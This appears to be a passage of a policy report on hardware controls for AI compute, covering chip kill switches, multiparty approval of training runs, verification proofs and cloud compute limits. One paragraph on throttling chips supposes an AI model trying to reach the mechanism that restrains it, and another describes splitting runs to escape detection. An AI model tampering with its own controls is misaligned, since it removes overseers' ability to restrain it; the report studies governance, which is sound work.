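This became a public argument in 2025. After the United States lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a back door, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports. Nvidia said it did not. Meanwhile, a US lawmaker had proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restricting whether they could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

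In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 and designed to let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the programme.

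Parts of this argument don't apply to the proposals that Sastry and others have discussed. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but a buyer would know about a licence and could inspect an open-source design like FlexHEG. Reber's list of equipment at risk also includes game consoles and casino machines, which fall outside the report's definition of an AI chip. However, openness doesn't remove the danger of a single point of failure, and Nvidia largely agrees with Sastry and co-authors about that danger. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to refuse such controls, since foreign customers may not want to buy chips that the US government can turn off.

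The Chip Security Act, the US bill on tracking chips, became part of the same dispute. A news report reposted as Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes, however, says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). That would prevent officials from using this bill to demand a kill switch, but the wording wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

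The wording could still change. In November 2026, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, but Congress had not yet released the full defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

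People who want remote disabling argue that fines and prosecutions come too late. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) bases its case for hardware on competition. It argues that governments can impose safety rules only if they can assure everyone that no serious attempt to break the rules would succeed. Without that assurance, each side will worry mainly about the other getting ahead. CNAS gives more ordinary examples, such as an owner who obtained chips illegally or refuses a legally required check. A licence would be particularly useful against smuggling, because officials could make a stolen chip nearly worthless without having to find it.

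The competition argument depends on an assurance that nobody can cheat, which would require locks far better than any that exist. Ansari proposes a lower standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, in which tampering is possible but leaves evidence. That seems more realistic, though it brings back the need for inspectors. It also doesn't solve the political problem Ansari identifies, that many states would refuse to depend on chips a foreign government could disable. In 2025 China questioned Nvidia about a back door that the company said didn't exist, and an openly announced off-switch would presumably meet more resistance.

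*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that normally run at full speed but slow down gradually when a threat appears, because a complete shutdown would also interrupt unrelated work on the same system. The threat here is the AI model itself, rather than a smuggler or a hostile state. Throttling would do less damage than a kill switch if triggered by mistake, but the mechanism would have to stay out of reach of the model it restrains. Sastry and colleagues raised the same concern about remote disabling.

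## Shared approval of large training runs, and limits on those who approve

Multiparty control, the third mechanism that Sastry and colleagues sketch, splits the decision to start a large training run among several parties, who each hold a key to a metaphorical "start switch". An expiring licence, by contrast, leaves one authority to decide who may use a chip. The authors think that only extreme scenarios may justify multiparty control.

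Sastry and his co-authors give an outline, and the details below are one way to fill it in. A developer describes a planned run: how many operations it will use, on which chips, with what data, and which safety tests will happen during it. The key-holders, who might be a government regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, each review the description. Those who are satisfied sign the workload, meaning the program the chips will execute. The chips check the signatures before starting, using the same sort of circuitry that would check a licence, and don't run the workload if one is missing.

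Since each signature covers one exact workload, a developer can't get a harmless run approved and then substitute another. But developers also alter long runs partway through, for instance to fix a fault or replace bad data. Requiring new signatures for every change could stop a 195-day run many times, while letting one signature cover a wide range of changes gives the developer back some of the freedom that the reviewers meant to take away. Ansari found no prototype of the scheme and says it also leaves open who would look after the keys, who would choose the signatories, and what should happen when one of them doesn't answer.

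Sastry and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are locks that stay shut until more than one authorised person has acted, which reduces the risk from one person's error or malice. The comparison shows little more than that a government will accept such a lock on equipment it values highly. The people who unlock a weapon all serve the government that owns it, and they only have to confirm that an order is valid. The key-holders for a training run might be the developer's rivals, and they would have to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A government also hopes never to unlock its weapons, whereas developers start training runs all the time and most of them are harmless, so wrongful refusals would be a regular problem.

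### Three fallible reviewers

This example uses invented error rates and assumes that three reviewers err independently. Each wrongly refuses a safe run 10% of the time and wrongly approves a dangerous one 20% of the time. If all three must approve, 0.9³ = 72.9% of safe runs get through and 27.1% are blocked. A dangerous run gets through only if all three reviewers wrongly approve it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The last two columns show what happens if one of the three stops reviewing honestly.

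| Signatures needed | Safe runs blocked | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs blocked if one reviewer refuses everything | Dangerous runs approved if one reviewer approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 4% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 10.4% | 19% | 36% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 48.8% | 1% | 100% |

Sastry and co-authors write that the scheme could diffuse power by making it harder for a lone actor to do something with huge consequences for everyone else. It could also concentrate "enormous power" in every party that holds a veto, and they note that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects in other fields. Both judgements hold for the version they describe, in which all parties must sign. A developer who has corrupted one reviewer still gets only 4% of dangerous runs approved, but a single stubborn reviewer can stop all AI training above the threshold. If two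 signatures are enough, nobody has a veto, but a corrupt reviewer does far more damage.

The value of that protection depends on how rare dangerous runs are. If 5 runs in 100 are dangerous, requiring the third signature blocks about 23 more safe runs and stops, on average, about half a dangerous one, or 48 safe runs blocked for each dangerous run stopped. That is a very bad trade-off unless the dangerous run would be a catastrophe, which fits Sastry and colleagues' view that only an extreme scenario might justify the scheme.

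### Vetoes between governments

Most later proposals make governments the reviewers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues extend the FlexHEG design so that a chip could require a licence for one specific training run. All or a majority of a set of governments would have to sign the licence, perhaps after the developer had passed an audit.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look more closely at shared control over the rules inside the chips. In their basic version, a few major states must all sign any change to the rules. This favours the party most relaxed about risk, because the old rules stay in place until it agrees to tighten them. A veto over training runs has the opposite effect, since no run can start without the consent of the most cautious party.

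Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that owners have to install updates. A state could then hold the others hostage by refusing to sign the next update and letting everybody's chips lock. It would gain most if it had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules when talks fail. They also suggest a permanent baseline, which they compare to a bill of rights, that allows small computations whatever the governments decide. They doubt that major states would accept majority voting on the rules themselves, because the others could vote together to hobble a chip or model that mainly one country uses. So the two-of-three arrangement, which blocks few safe runs in the example, may be the harder one to negotiate.

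Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a cruder proposal in *d/acc*. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures wouldn't name a device, so the bodies could not keep one chip running without keeping all of them running. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two if AI seems about to cause a disaster. Buterin prefers this to a legal shutdown order because governments would tend to exempt their own militaries from an order.

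The all-or-nothing rule deals well with favouritism, and the signatories don't have to assess anyone's training run. But any one of the three could halt every industrial AI chip, even by accident. Without a grace period, if each body independently missed one weekly signature in a thousand, there would be a 14% chance of an unplanned worldwide stop within a year. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap because, he says, what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

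### What the reviewers need to know

Real reviewers' errors probably wouldn't be independent, as they were in the example. If all three reviewers rely on the same misleading description from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, three reviewers do no better than one, and 20% of dangerous runs get through. Reviewers therefore need good information, much of which developers keep secret from competitors and foreign governments.

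Sastry and co-authors suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic proofs let someone show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stayed under a size limit without revealing the model's design.

Later research hasn't made this practical for training at the largest scales. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, a way of adapting an existing model that takes little compute, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, the proof for the full 195-day run would occupy the same 20,000 chips for more than 500 years. Proving a finished model's output is much easier, and one company's system does so for a 31-billion-parameter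 model at 53 tokens (word fragments) a second on a single H100. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* attributes the difficulty of training proofs to the length of training, its randomness and the dependence of each step on all the earlier ones.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the whole of training "prohibitively expensive" and instead prove a finished model's score on a test. The developer first commits to the model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. The auditor chooses the test material only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The developer then proves the score without showing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token text, and checking the proof took under half a second.

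That would be useful before a release or at a pause partway through training, but it would come too late to help decide whether to start. More efficient proofs wouldn't solve this problem. Although a developer can prove facts about a program and a dataset in advance, nobody can prove what the resulting model will be able to do, so reviewers would still have to forecast it.

Other methods rely on hardware or inspection instead of pure cryptography. In the FlexHEG design, each chip would issue a signed receipt for its share of the work, and the chips could combine the receipts into a single statement that training a model took less than a given amount of compute. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the unsolved problem that a developer might disguise computation done elsewhere as training data. Ansari describes another proposal, also still in need of research, in which the developer saves snapshots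 during training and inspectors rerun selected stretches on a cluster that both sides trust.

### Conditions on rented compute

Digital norm enforcement, the fourth mechanism, relies on the cloud providers that already hold the chips. A regulator limits how much compute a customer may use without meeting conditions such as an audit, and the provider enforces the limit. The provider can restrict access at any time if it detects a possible violation.

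Sastry and co-authors want regulators to set the terms for who qualifies, rather than leaving this to providers, because a provider earns money from every customer it admits. Providers would carry out those terms, much as internet companies already shut down illegal online drug markets. A mistake would also do less harm than under multiparty control, because a customer wrongly refused by one provider could appeal or go elsewhere, and nobody else's computers would stop.

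Ansari rates cloud access control as deployable now. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at code or data. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, so a single provider would be very unlikely to miss it, though several providers might if the run were split between them. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could present the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate jobs, each small enough to escape notice. Providers would have to share information to catch this, and a customer could still move to a country with looser rules. The scheme also doesn't cover companies that train in their own data centres, which include some of the developers with the most compute.

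### Five guardrails

Whoever gives the approvals could abuse the position. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture the regulator, and that governments with centralised power have used it to suppress dissent and have managed their economies badly. They recommend five guardrails:

1. Exclude small-scale computing and chips not made for AI. By their estimate, AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.
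2. Protect privacy, ideally by telling the regulator only whether a computation complied.
3. Use compute controls only for harms that justify prevention in advance, such as those too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Limit by law what regulators may control and ask for, and provide checks such as judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

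Sastry and colleagues don't score their own mechanisms against this list. Whether a mechanism meets the third and fifth guardrails depends mostly on how governments use it, but the designs differ in how well they meet the other three.

| Mechanism | Spares small users | Protects privacy | Easy to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Yes, if limited to data-centre chips | Mostly, as they give only a rough location | Yes, through software |
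| Compute cap | Yes | Yes, as nobody inspects the work | No, if fixed in hardware |
| Expiring licence | Only if small jobs need no licence | Yes, if the chip only counts operations | Yes, at each renewal |
| Multiparty control | Yes, with a size threshold | Poorly, as reviewers need details | Only if the key-holders agree |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | Yes, consumer hardware is exempt | Yes, signatories learn nothing about the work | No, it covers whichever chips have the part |
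| Cloud conditions | Yes, with a size threshold | Partly, as providers must identify customers | Yes |

A compute cap does badly on the third guardrail because it would block every large cluster in advance, including those for ordinary science. Multiparty control could meet that guardrail if governments used it only for the few runs that might be catastrophic. Multiparty control does worst on the fifth guardrail, because a court can order its own country's regulator to reconsider a refusal but can't order a foreign government to sign. For ordinary operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that someone's chips would be disabled only if all of them refused. If the same rule applied to approving training runs, nearly half of dangerous runs would get through, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows.

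### Unsettled law

Even within one country, the law is unclear about how far a government can make a company open up its hardware. In their May 2024 Lawfare article *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio cite the dispute between Apple and the FBI as a warning. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Before a district court could hear the case, the FBI paid an outside party to break into the phone, so the legal question stayed open. The Chip Security Act would settle part of that question for exported chips, because Congress would impose the duty explicitly, but it wouldn't give anyone authority to approve training runs.

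Bernabei and colleagues also ask who the verifiers would be, how they would keep what they learn secure, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or trade secrets. They want chips to record only a few things, such as snapshots of the model's weights and whether a run passed a compute threshold. Recording the threshold is a modest request, but the weights are the most valuable thing a developer has, and handing over snapshots would create the leak that the rule is supposed to prevent. The fingerprints that Liang and colleagues use would be safer.

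The 2024 Lawfare article cited the 2023 US executive order on large training runs, which also made cloud companies identify foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to Ansari, though, the EU has no independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report. Bernabei and colleagues were also hopeful that companies would cooperate, since the leading AI developers had made voluntary safety commitments. But any hardware scheme would need the cooperation of chipmakers, and in 2025 Nvidia campaigned against built-in controls.

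They conclude that the main obstacle is political rather than technological. That may be true of cloud conditions, but multiparty control has no prototype, and its privacy depends on proofs that nobody can yet produce at the necessary scale. The politics are also slow. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first US proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the speech that began serious talks on what became the International Atomic Energy Agency. Negotiating the agency's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another. At that pace, a proposal made in 2027 would produce a working agency in 2038.
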